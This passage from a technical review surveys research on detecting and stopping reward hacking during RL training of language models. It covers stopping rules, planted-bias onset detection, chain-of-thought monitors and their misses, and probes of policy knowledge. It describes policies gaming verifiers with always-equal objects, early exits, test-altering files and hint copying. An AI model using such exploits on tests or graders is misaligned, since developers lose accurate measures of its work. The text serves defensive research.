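Developers can reduce false alarms by counting only falls larger than a set margin. With a margin of one standard error and k = 2, the chance of stopping a flat run within ten evaluations drops from 77% to about 12%. With a margin, larger tests help because they shrink the standard error, which lets developers use a smaller margin in percentage points. The margin also makes the rule slower to detect a real decline. If true performance falls by one standard error between evaluations, a given pair of consecutive changes will both be falls about 54% of the time, but both will exceed the margin only 17% of the time.

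A second option is to pause the run when the alarm goes off and test the last three checkpoints again on new tasks. On a flat run, the new scores will fall in the same order only one time in six. Requiring this confirmation lowers the chance of a false stop within ten evaluations to at most 22%. That is about as good as waiting for a third fall, and it requires two or three extra evaluations instead of more training. If the new scores don't confirm the decline, the developers can resume from the latest checkpoint, provided they saved the optimizer's state with it.

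None of these changes help if the held-out evaluator makes the same mistakes as the verifier. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, for example, the gold judge's score was rising, so a patience rule based on it would have let the hacking continue.

### A rule with a guarantee

A patience rule can stop a run only after performance falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that stops the run before performance falls, using only the proxy reward and a limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

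The researchers work with problems that have a finite number of situations and actions. They write a policy's occupancy measure as a list η of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. A reward function is a list of the same length that gives the reward for each of those actions. The policy's expected reward J is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. Both lists are vectors, so the researchers can treat training as movement through a space and compare two reward functions by the angle between them.

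Before measuring the angle, they remove any part of a reward that is the same for all policies. Two rewards that then point in the same direction rank all policies identically. If the angle is 90 degrees, a step in the direction that increases proxy reward fastest leaves true reward unchanged.

The occupancy measures that policies can produce fill a shape with flat sides, because a policy can't take an action less than 0% of the time. If training starts inside this shape, the policy first moves in the direction of the proxy reward. As long as the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a side, it can't keep going in the same direction, so it slides along the side in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If this new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward, as it may be, true reward starts to fall.

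Suppose developers don't know the true reward but are confident that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy, where θ is less than 90 degrees. Theorem 1 concerns a move from policy A to policy B. Some reward within θ of the proxy falls during this move if and only if

[J(B) − J(A)] / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < ‖R‖ sin θ

where J is expected proxy reward, ‖η_B − η_A‖ is the distance between the two occupancy measures and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector.

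The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour. If the move makes an angle φ with the proxy, this equals ‖R‖ cos φ. A reward within an angle θ of the proxy can be as far as φ + θ from the move. The move lowers that reward if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which is possible exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ.

For example, suppose θ is 30 degrees, so sin θ is 0.5, and the proxy vector has length 1. The first stretch of training follows the proxy and gains 1 unit of reward per unit of change. After the policy reaches a side, its path turns 40 degrees away from the proxy and the gain drops to 0.77, which is still safe. At the next side, the path is 65 degrees from the proxy and the gain is 0.42, which is below 0.5. The true reward could be up to 95 degrees from the path, so the developers should stop before making this move.

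Corollary 1 turns the theorem into a stopping rule. Training should stop at the first policy whose next step would raise the proxy reward by less than ‖R‖ sin θ per unit of change. If the gain per unit keeps shrinking, this policy has the highest worst-case true reward of any on the path. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the gain does shrink under *steepest ascent*, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and they expect most training methods to behave roughly like this. If the gain doesn't shrink steadily, the rule may stop training at a worse policy than necessary, but it still prevents a fall in true reward.

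The paper's pseudocode appears to reverse the inequality, because its loop continues while the gain is *at or below* the bound. The first step normally has a gain of ‖R‖, which is above the bound, so the loop would end before any training. Implementations should follow the corollary instead.

The researchers tested the rule on small simulated problems, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. They created proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in different proportions, and computed policies at increasing levels of optimization. True reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and the rule prevented the drop in all of them.

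The stopping rule also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. In about four-fifths of the cases there was no drop to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward or make no difference. In the 65-degree example, the true reward could be anywhere from 35 to 95 degrees from the path, and it decreases only if that angle is above 90 degrees. The rule stops anyway because it protects against the worst case. It tended to lose less reward when the proxy was close to the true reward.

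The guarantee no longer holds if the true reward is further from the proxy than developers assumed, and in the worst case the result is as bad as training without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle between the two rewards from the data used to learn the reward, or from expert judgements of true reward.

That would be hard to do for a language model. When the model gives one answer to one prompt, the occupancy measure is the probability of each possible response, and the cosine of the angle is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards with every possible response counted equally. Nearly all possible responses are gibberish, so the angle depends mostly on text that the policy will never write, and people's ratings of ordinary answers would be of little help in estimating it. Developers could instead track how much proxy reward the policy gains per nat of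 KL divergence, but the theorem would no longer apply because KL is a different kind of distance.

The rule stops training early even when the proxy is good. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so the rule ends training once the gain per unit of change falls below 44% of its maximum. At a correlation of 0.5, the threshold is 87%.

The rule could be more useful as a signal to collect more data about the true reward, and Karwowski and colleagues propose checking it during training for this purpose. If developers learn from new judgements that the proxy is closer to the true reward than they had assumed, θ shrinks and training can continue. The researchers also derive a training objective that maximises worst-case true reward over all policies, instead of picking the best point on one path. This objective rewards occupancy in the direction of the proxy and penalises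 occupancy at right angles to it, with a larger penalty for a larger θ.

### When stopping early can help

Early stopping helps only if true performance rises before it falls. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that this depends partly on how many of the passing responses are already wrong when training starts. Their verifier accepts every correct response but also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. If the verifier accepts a share p of all responses, and a share q of those are hacks, then the share of correct responses is

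p(1 − q)

Training raises the acceptance rate, p. If p goes from 70% to 80% while the hacked share of accepted responses rises from 30% to 35%, the share of all responses that are correct improves from 49% to 52%. If the hacked share rises to 42% instead, the correct share falls to about 46%, although the reward has gone up by the same amount.

The researchers first studied a small artificial problem with eight prompts, each with 16 correct responses, 16 hacks and 16 responses that the verifier rejects. They could calculate the effect of training exactly. The policy uses the same weights for all responses, so making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others with similar features.

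Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the directions in which the weights would have to move to raise the log probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses fastest. The hacked share grows whenever

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative. It represents the reinforcement hacks get from the reward they already receive, and if the directions are fixed, it grows with the share of responses that are hacks. The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses.

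In the main experiment, the verifier initially accepted two-thirds of responses. The first term started at −1 and the second at 4q, so the hacked share grows from the start if it is above 25%.

| Initial hacked share | Sum of the two terms at the start | Share of correct responses during training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | Rose throughout |
| 30% | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | +1.0 | Fell throughout |

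Stopping early is useful only in the middle case. When the hacked share was 10%, stopping early would have prevented further improvement, at least over the period the researchers simulated. When it was 50%, the starting policy was the best one, and the developers would have needed a better verifier or a different starting model.

The 25% threshold is specific to this artificial problem. Moya and colleagues kept the initial hacked share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. When they made these less like the hacks, correctness rose briefly and then began to fall. When they made them more like the hacks, correctness rose throughout, because learning to avoid the rejected responses also steered the policy away from hacks. In programming, an honest attempt that fails probably looks more like an honest success than like an exploit. The first term would then be close to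 zero, and little would oppose the growth of hacking.

An experiment with a real language model gave the same result as the worst case. Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and the wrong earlier ones, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on equal numbers of correct responses and hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Correctness had fallen while reward rose, so stopping later would only have made the result worse.

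Correcting the training worked far better. The researchers checked some of the accepted responses for correctness and used the results to steer the policy away from hacks, adjusting the strength of the correction so that it didn't slow the rise in acceptance. When they checked a quarter of accepted responses, 95.2% of test answers were correct. Checking all of them raised this to 97.2%. The checks were always accurate, which human audits of harder tasks would not be.

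Developers can estimate the initial hacked share before training by inspecting a sample of responses that pass the verifier. If a quarter are hacks, a sample of 200 gives a standard error of about three percentage points. A high share is a good reason to fix the verifier before starting. Hacking can still grow when the initial share is low. The average can hide prompts on which only an exploit passes, and cheating in Khalifa and colleagues' runs grew from rates close to zero.

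The inspection has to use information from outside the training loop. Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients of a run would be identical if every accepted response were correct. A rule based only on these records therefore can't be guaranteed to detect hacking, however much data it has, unless it also assumes something about how hacks differ from correct responses.

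### Improvement after the reward levels off

Stopping a run when the training reward stops rising could be premature. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 1,000 steps to answer questions with a search tool. Average reward showed no upward trend between steps 850 and 1,000, but the number of test questions the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts rose from 78 to 81 out of 100. These were "bridge" questions, where the model has to use the result of one search to write the next.

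A change of this kind can be easy to miss in the average reward. Suppose the model's success rate on three of 100 questions rises from zero to 2%. The average goes up by only 0.06 percentage points, but the model has a 73% chance of solving each of the three at least once in 64 attempts.

The reward record was also too noisy to establish that learning had stopped. Each batch contained two questions with eight attempts at each, and average batch reward ranged from 0 to 0.94. If batch averages have a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference in mean reward between the first and second halves of the last 150 steps has a standard error of about four percentage points, so an improvement of five points would be hard to detect.

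The evidence for a real gain is also weak, because a net change of three questions in one run of one model could easily be due to chance. On single attempts, the trained model answered 33.5% of the bridge questions correctly, slightly down from 36.3% before reinforcement learning. The extra training may therefore have been worthwhile for a system that makes many attempts and can recognise the right answer, but not for one that answers each question once. Developers need to decide which kind of system they care about before they choose a score for the stopping rule.

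A policy may still learn from prompts it already solves, which is another reason not to stop too soon when nearly every group earns full marks. Yang and colleagues improved policies by adding deliberately wrong solutions to groups of correct ones. They also tried this during a run, periodically looking for prompts that the policy had newly mastered and adding wrong solutions to those groups as well. By step 80 they had found 443 such prompts, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, had risen from 22.1% to 32.7%. They describe this as a preliminary test.

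The wrong solutions had to be realistic. When the researchers took correct solutions and replaced only the final answer, Qwen3-4B averaged 33.38 over the eight benchmarks, worse than the 38.74 it reached with ordinary GRPO. Adding imaginary responses with zero reward to each group also gave the real responses a nonzero advantage, but every version did worse than ordinary GRPO on the same model. A larger training signal therefore helps only if it contains information about which solutions are better.

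These results support changing how a run uses its prompts, but they don't show that continuing the same run unchanged would have brought the same gains. They also come from mathematics problems with known answers. With a flawed verifier, every response in a group may earn full reward through the same exploit. Ordinary GRPO would give all of those responses zero advantage. But if developers replace two responses in a group of eight with deliberately wrong solutions, the other six each get an advantage of about +0.58, and training reinforces the exploit again. Before reusing prompts this way, developers should read some of the passing responses to check that they solve the problem.

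## Detecting the onset of reward hacking from the run itself

Reward hacking usually spreads gradually, so the measured onset depends on how common it must be before it counts. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the judge gave a bonus to answers built in three labelled parts. The share of high-scoring answers with this format reached 20% at step 171 and 30% at step 311, so raising the threshold from 20% to 30% delays the measured onset by 140 steps. When the bonus was for a stock closing phrase instead, the share rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, so almost any threshold would give a similar onset.

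Researchers can only test an onset detector on runs whose onset they already know, and ordinary runs don't provide one.

### A reference onset from planted biases

Wang and colleagues' solution is CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), the set-up in which they added 0.5 to a clean rubric score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. At each step t they compute two quantities:

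G(t) = average training reward − average clean score

M(t) = share of high-scoring responses that contain the shortcut

The researchers average G and M separately over five steps. The onset is the first step at which both averages reach their thresholds. Because the choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, they try three for G (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for M (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). The most common onset among the twelve combinations is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest give a range.

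The clean score cancels out of G, so errors by the clean judge don't affect it. A gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of the responses earned the bonus. M overstates how common the shortcut is, because a response counts as high-scoring at 0.99 or above, and a response with the bonus reaches that threshold with a clean score of only 0.49.

Neither condition requires the clean score to have stopped rising, although Wang and colleagues' definition of reward hacking does. Their onset marks when a shortcut became common. True performance may have peaked earlier or may still be improving, so the onset isn't necessarily the best place to stop.

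Five of the researchers also labelled 120 responses from four runs without seeing the training step or the score. They agreed closely on whether the shortcut was absent, emerging or dominant. Their agreement shows that people can recognise the shortcuts consistently, but not that the thresholds pick the right step.

| Training data and rewarded feature | Reference onset | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
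| Medical questions, friendly closing tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions, favoured phrase | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, favoured words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Medical questions, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

### Why some shortcuts appear sooner

The odds ratio in the table compares how often the shortcut appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps:

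odds ratio = (odds of the shortcut among good answers) / (odds of the shortcut among poor answers)

An answer is good if its clean score is above 0.5. For example, if 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones contain a phrase, the odds ratio is 0.25/0.111, or 2.25.

Shortcuts with higher odds ratios tended to appear sooner (the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset in the table is −0.83). Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies good answers, training reinforces it along with those answers, even before the policy has learned much from the bonus itself. Features found mostly in poor answers would not get this early reinforcement.

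The explanation is plausible, but six runs is a small sample, and the researchers' follow-up weakens the case. They repeated the three-part format run and the medical phrase run with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both sizes, the format had the higher odds ratio but appeared more than 180 steps after the phrase. When they measured the odds ratio over only the first 30 steps, it predicted the wrong order at all three bonus sizes. They still conclude that the relationship holds at every size.

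A larger bonus brought the onset forward. The onset for the medical phrase moved from step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 to step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. But bonus size had little effect on how fast the shortcut spread afterwards. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% at every bonus size, and the phrase took 29, 18 and 20 steps to go from 20% to 60%.

How hard the feature is to produce seems to matter more. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the favoured words in all 300 attempts, but the three-part format only 66% of the time. The format was also the only shortcut that spread slowly after its onset.

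Developers who relied on general benchmarks would have missed most of this. The policy that learned to praise itself while following instructions scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, up from 10.3 before training, even though its instruction-following score had dropped sharply. Training without the bonus produced an Arena-Hard score of 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge also gives higher scores for some of the same habits.

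Even a benchmark in the right field can mislead if developers compare the policy only with its starting point. On HealthBench, the policies trained with bonuses for the phrase and the friendly tone scored 44.4 and 43.2. Both beat the untrained model's 42.8, so training would seem to have helped a little. The policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4, but developers don't have that policy for comparison when the bias is part of their only judge.

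### Agents that read the training log

Moya and colleagues' proof implies that a detector that uses only the training log needs some assumption about how hacks differ from correct answers. A language model given the log already has such assumptions built in, because it has its own standard for a good answer.

Wang and colleagues built an agent to detect the onset of reward hacking. It has access to each response with its prompt, training step, rubric and total score, but not to the clean score or the bonus. It first compares early and late responses to find a habit that has become more common. It then measures how often the habit appears at several steps, narrows the search to the steps where the frequency rises, and reads high-scoring responses from that part of the run.

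They compared it with Claude Code, a general programming agent, and with fixed monitors that read the policy's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and its answer. The monitors read three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately.

| Detector | Total error over the detected runs (steps) | Error outside the reference ranges | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
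| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 |
| The same, with scores | 300 | 255 | 3 |

The three-part format run accounted for 82 of the best agent's 120 steps of error, though the agent's answer there was still within the reference range. Much of the agent's lead over the other detectors seems to come from its search procedure, since Claude Code and the fixed monitors did worse with the same Qwen3.5-plus model. Both monitors missed all three medical runs. A single answer that ends with a friendly phrase looks normal, and the problem becomes visible only when nearly every answer ends that way.

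The monitors were also erratic. On four runs that the researchers tested repeatedly, the no-score monitor's estimates had a standard deviation of about 164 steps, compared with about eight for the best agent.

A detector can closely estimate when reward hacking begins and still misidentify the exploit. The agent using Qwen3.5-397B was off by one step on the medical self-praise run, but it described the problem as a formatting template, so developers who acted on its report would have fixed the wrong flaw.

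The agents didn't know which bias the researchers had planted, so this was a partial test of detecting unknown exploits. But every run had just one familiar, visible bias, and every policy had four billion parameters. The agents also worked from the complete log of a finished run. An agent monitoring a live run at step 100 would have no later answers to compare with the early ones, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether an agent could flag the hacking in time to stop training.

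### False alarms on clean runs

All six runs in the detector comparison contained hacking, so the comparison can't show how often the detectors raise false alarms. Wang and colleagues had suitable controls, including two runs in which the policy never learned to exploit the bonus and others with no bonus, but they don't report running the detectors on them. The detection rate is also uncertain, because a detector that catches only 61% of hacked runs would still catch all six about 5% of the time.

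Some alarms came much too early, which is weak evidence of how the detectors would behave on a clean run. Claude Code with Haiku placed the onset of medical self-praise at step 158 instead of 460, and attributed it to longer answers. With Opus, it placed the onset of the three-part format at step 121 instead of 301. The monitor without scores was 146 steps early on one self-praise run. These detectors may have picked up rare early cases of hacking, but they may also have misclassified ordinary changes in style as hacking, in which case they would probably do the same on a clean run.

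False alarms matter more when developers check a run repeatedly. If a detector has a 2% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, it will interrupt about a third of clean runs within 20 checks. If another detector flags 95% of hacked runs and 20% of clean ones over their full length, and three runs in ten involve hacking, about a third of its alarms will be false.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

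Another group of methods uses signals inside a model. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the *self-internalization gap*, which compares what a policy writes when it can see the grading rubric with what it would write without it. At each checkpoint, the policy answers 300 prompts ten times each with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then compute the average log probability per token of every answer twice, once with the rubric present and once with only the prompt:

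Δ = average of [log probability without the rubric − log probability with it]

If answers written with the rubric have an average per-token log-probability of −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it, the difference Δ is −0.30. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them, these answers become more probable without the rubric, and Δ rises toward zero. −Δ is a sample estimate of the per-token KL divergence between the policy's answer distributions with and without the rubric.

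In the four main runs, Δ correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the score from the held-out panel of three frontier models. Two quantities that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training verifier's score peaked at or near the end. Δ rose and then levelled off or fell with the two weak verifiers, but kept rising to the final checkpoint with the two strong ones.

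The researchers checked two other explanations for the rise in Δ. One was that the answers written with the rubric got worse, but the panel's scores for those answers stayed stable. The other was that answers got longer, but they grew most in the runs where Δ stalled.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with larger policies. Δ peaked at the same step as the panel's score for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and 75 steps earlier for the 32-billion-parameter model. Stopping at Δ's peak would have reduced panel reward by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the verifier's peak, though both losses are small by this measure.

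These runs are a better test for unknown exploits than CHERRL, because the researchers planted none and the policies found weaknesses that GPT-4o-mini already had as a grader. The two strong-verifier runs also served as rough controls, since Δ gave no clear signal to stop while the panel's score was still improving. But there were only two of them, and each configuration had a single random seed.

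Δ can't reveal what the rubric leaves out, because it uses the policy's rubric-guided answers as the target. In the medical run with the strong verifier, Δ kept rising even though judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the starting model's answers.

The researchers found all these peaks after training had ended. During a run, developers can't tell that the latest value is the peak until later values fall, so they would need something like a patience rule. With checkpoints every 25 steps, a rule that requires two consecutive falls can't stop a run until at least 50 steps after the peak. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, that delay would probably have done little harm, because the checkpoints that the verifier scored highest near the end of training lost at most 1.81% of the panel reward. The delay would do more harm if the decline were sharper.

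### Outliers in a reward model, and stress tests

The self-internalization gap requires a written rubric. For learned reward models, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a different signal in *InfoRM*. Their reward model compresses each response into a short vector before scoring it, and is trained to keep information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. The vectors for over-optimised responses tended to be outliers, far from those for the model's responses before reinforcement learning.

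To measure this, they group the trained policy's responses into clusters and compute the *cluster separation index*:

CSI = Σ (number of responses in the cluster) × (distance from its centre to the nearest response from the starting model)

For example, 90 responses in a cluster 0.2 units away and ten in a cluster 3 units away give 18 + 30 = 48, so the small, distant cluster contributes more than the large one. A sharp rise in the index suggests that the policy has started producing unusual responses that the reward model scores highly, and the researchers proposed using it to decide when to stop. Later work by the same group measures each response's *Mahalanobis distance*, which adjusts for how much the starting model's vectors normally vary in each direction, and tracks the share of responses that are too far away to be ordinary variation.

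This method doesn't need a list of exploits, and Miao and colleagues tested it with reward models of up to seven billion parameters. But an outlier isn't necessarily an exploit, because a policy that learns a valuable new way of answering may also produce vectors unlike the starting model's. The method can also miss an exploit if the vector doesn't capture the feature that distinguishes it. It has no direct equivalent when the verifier is a set of program tests, because tests have no learned representation to inspect.

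In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026), Shihab, Akter and Sharma alter features that should not affect quality, such as formatting, check that the meaning is unchanged, and measure how much the evaluator's score moves.

Suppose a judge's average score rises from 0.60 to 0.75 during training. If the same answers in plain text would have scored 0.60 at the start and 0.64 at the end, formatting accounts for 0.11 of the 0.15 gain. Developers could repeat this test at each checkpoint, but it only covers features they think to change. Wang and colleagues report testing the method on systems other than language models and on models trained with DPO, so it is still unclear how well it detects the onset of reward hacking in reinforcement learning with a rubric judge.

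### Asking the policy about exploits

Signs of hacking may appear in a policy's knowledge before they appear in its behavior. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) call this knowledge PRIME and test for it by questioning the policy directly.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 14-billion-parameter programming model, on competition problems with an incomplete set of tests. The three ways to cheat were to return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit the program before a test fails, or add a file that changes how the tests run. A complete set of tests, kept out of training, supplied the gold reward. A response counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

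At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy a fixed collection of such hacks and asked three questions about each one. Does this solve the task? Would a limited evaluator accept it? Is there a way it could pass despite failing the task? Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is

Φ = share of the hacks for which all three answers score 4 or more

The researchers defined sustained onset as the first checkpoint where at least 25% of the policy's own responses were hacks for two evaluations in a row. This happened at about step 164. Φ passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier, at about step 124, but the researchers chose the 0.35 threshold to describe the curves and did not fix it in advance.

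The score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate showed. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of responses were hacks, the hack rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with a low Φ and 37% for those with a high Φ. Checkpoints with a hack rate of 15–30% but a low Φ reached only 25% after the same number of steps.

But the policy's gold pass rate peaked near step 100, then fell from 0.49 to 0.12. The warning at step 124 came before hacking was common but after true performance had begun to fall. At that stage, more of the policy's programs were passing the incomplete tests while only partly solving the problem, which this definition doesn't count as hacking. A developer who waited for either signal would have had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

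A high Φ also doesn't mean the policy is currently hacking. Beigi and colleagues took a checkpoint from step 180 and continued training it on the gold reward. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but Φ stayed at about 0.73. The high score still reflected a real risk, because when the researchers restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps.

The team also looked for the same knowledge in the network's activations. For each of the three questions, they computed a direction in activation space by subtracting the average activation for low-scoring answers from the average for high-scoring ones. Activity along these directions rose a few steps before the policy's answers improved. Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy without an evaluator barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.59. But the directions came from a checkpoint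 at step 200, after hacking was established, so developers couldn't have used them to stop that run early.

The published comparison by size covers models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest model ended with a Φ of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, and the largest with a Φ of 0.78 and a hack rate of 65%. But the same Φ can correspond to different hack rates in different models. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest Φ, 0.82, but hacked only 48% of the time.

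All these results concern programming and three exploits the researchers knew about. When they blocked two of the three, the policy switched to the remaining one, and its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of it did, so the score can follow a shift between known exploits. Building the collection of hacks requires examples that fool the tests, so the method hasn't been shown to give warning of an exploit nobody has found. The researchers also didn't use Φ to stop a run.

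### Forecasting the onset before training

Auditing the verifier before training can show that hacking is likely, but not when it will become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the timing by simulating how behaviour spreads from prompt to prompt. They define onset as the first step when at least half of the sampled responses are hacks, a much later point than in CHERRL or the PRIME experiments.

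For every training prompt, the simulator stores the probability of a correct response, a hack or anything else. At each step it draws responses from these probabilities, calculates group-relative advantages as GRPO would, and updates the probabilities. If Δ is how far training has moved the log odds of hacking on one prompt, a simplified form of the update is

new Δ = Δ + η(AΔ + b)

where η follows the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the tendency that the prompt already has, and b adds the effect of what the policy did on all the prompts in the batch. A hack rewarded on one problem can therefore make hacking more likely on others. The simulator learns A and b from completed runs.

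Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs on LeetCode problems, but for the main test they fitted the simulator to only ten, all of which trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with the same recipe. They then used the simulator to predict when reward hacking would begin in a four-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, which varied the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt. In most of these runs, as in Wong and colleagues' experiment, the policy could cheat by defining its own test function.

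| Method | Error in the median onset | Loss for the early-onset estimate | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.079 | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each recipe | 23.5% | 0.083 | 0.67 |

The researchers checked each method against five other real runs of the same recipe. Real runs did worse partly because onset varies so much between random seeds that five runs give a poor estimate of the median. One recipe, with a lower learning rate, had zero error under both methods, probably because hacking never reached 50% and the onset therefore defaulted to the last step. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

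The middle column is more relevant to deciding how long to train. It scores predictions of the step by which the earliest fifth of runs have reached onset, and penalizes predictions that are too late more heavily than those that are too early. On this score, the simulator was barely better than five real runs.

The simulator also saves less compute than its small runs suggest. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model, but the simulator also needs the larger model's initial probabilities for every prompt. To get these, the researchers sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, about a million in total. An average run generates roughly a twentieth as many, although sampling takes less compute per response than training. The method therefore makes most sense when developers want to compare many recipes for the same model and prompts.

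Deng and colleagues used the simulator this way to choose the order of the prompts. They designed several orders intended to delay hacking, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and trained real policies on them. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the rate of correct, honest answers before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. They don't compare these four with the designs they rejected, so some of the gain may have come from the designs themselves rather than from using the simulator to choose among them.

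Putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives, possibly because it concentrated the hard problems late in the run, and hard problems produce few honest successes to compete with an exploit. Sampling more responses per prompt also made hacking start earlier. If a policy uses an exploit once in a thousand responses, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing it, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance.

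This tests real training decisions, made before the runs began, not during them. It relied on exploits that a program could already recognise, since the simulator learns from responses labelled as hacks. An exploit that appeared in none of the reference runs or initial samples would have no label of its own, and the simulator would count it as a correct answer or an ordinary failure. The test also went only from 0.6 to four billion parameters.
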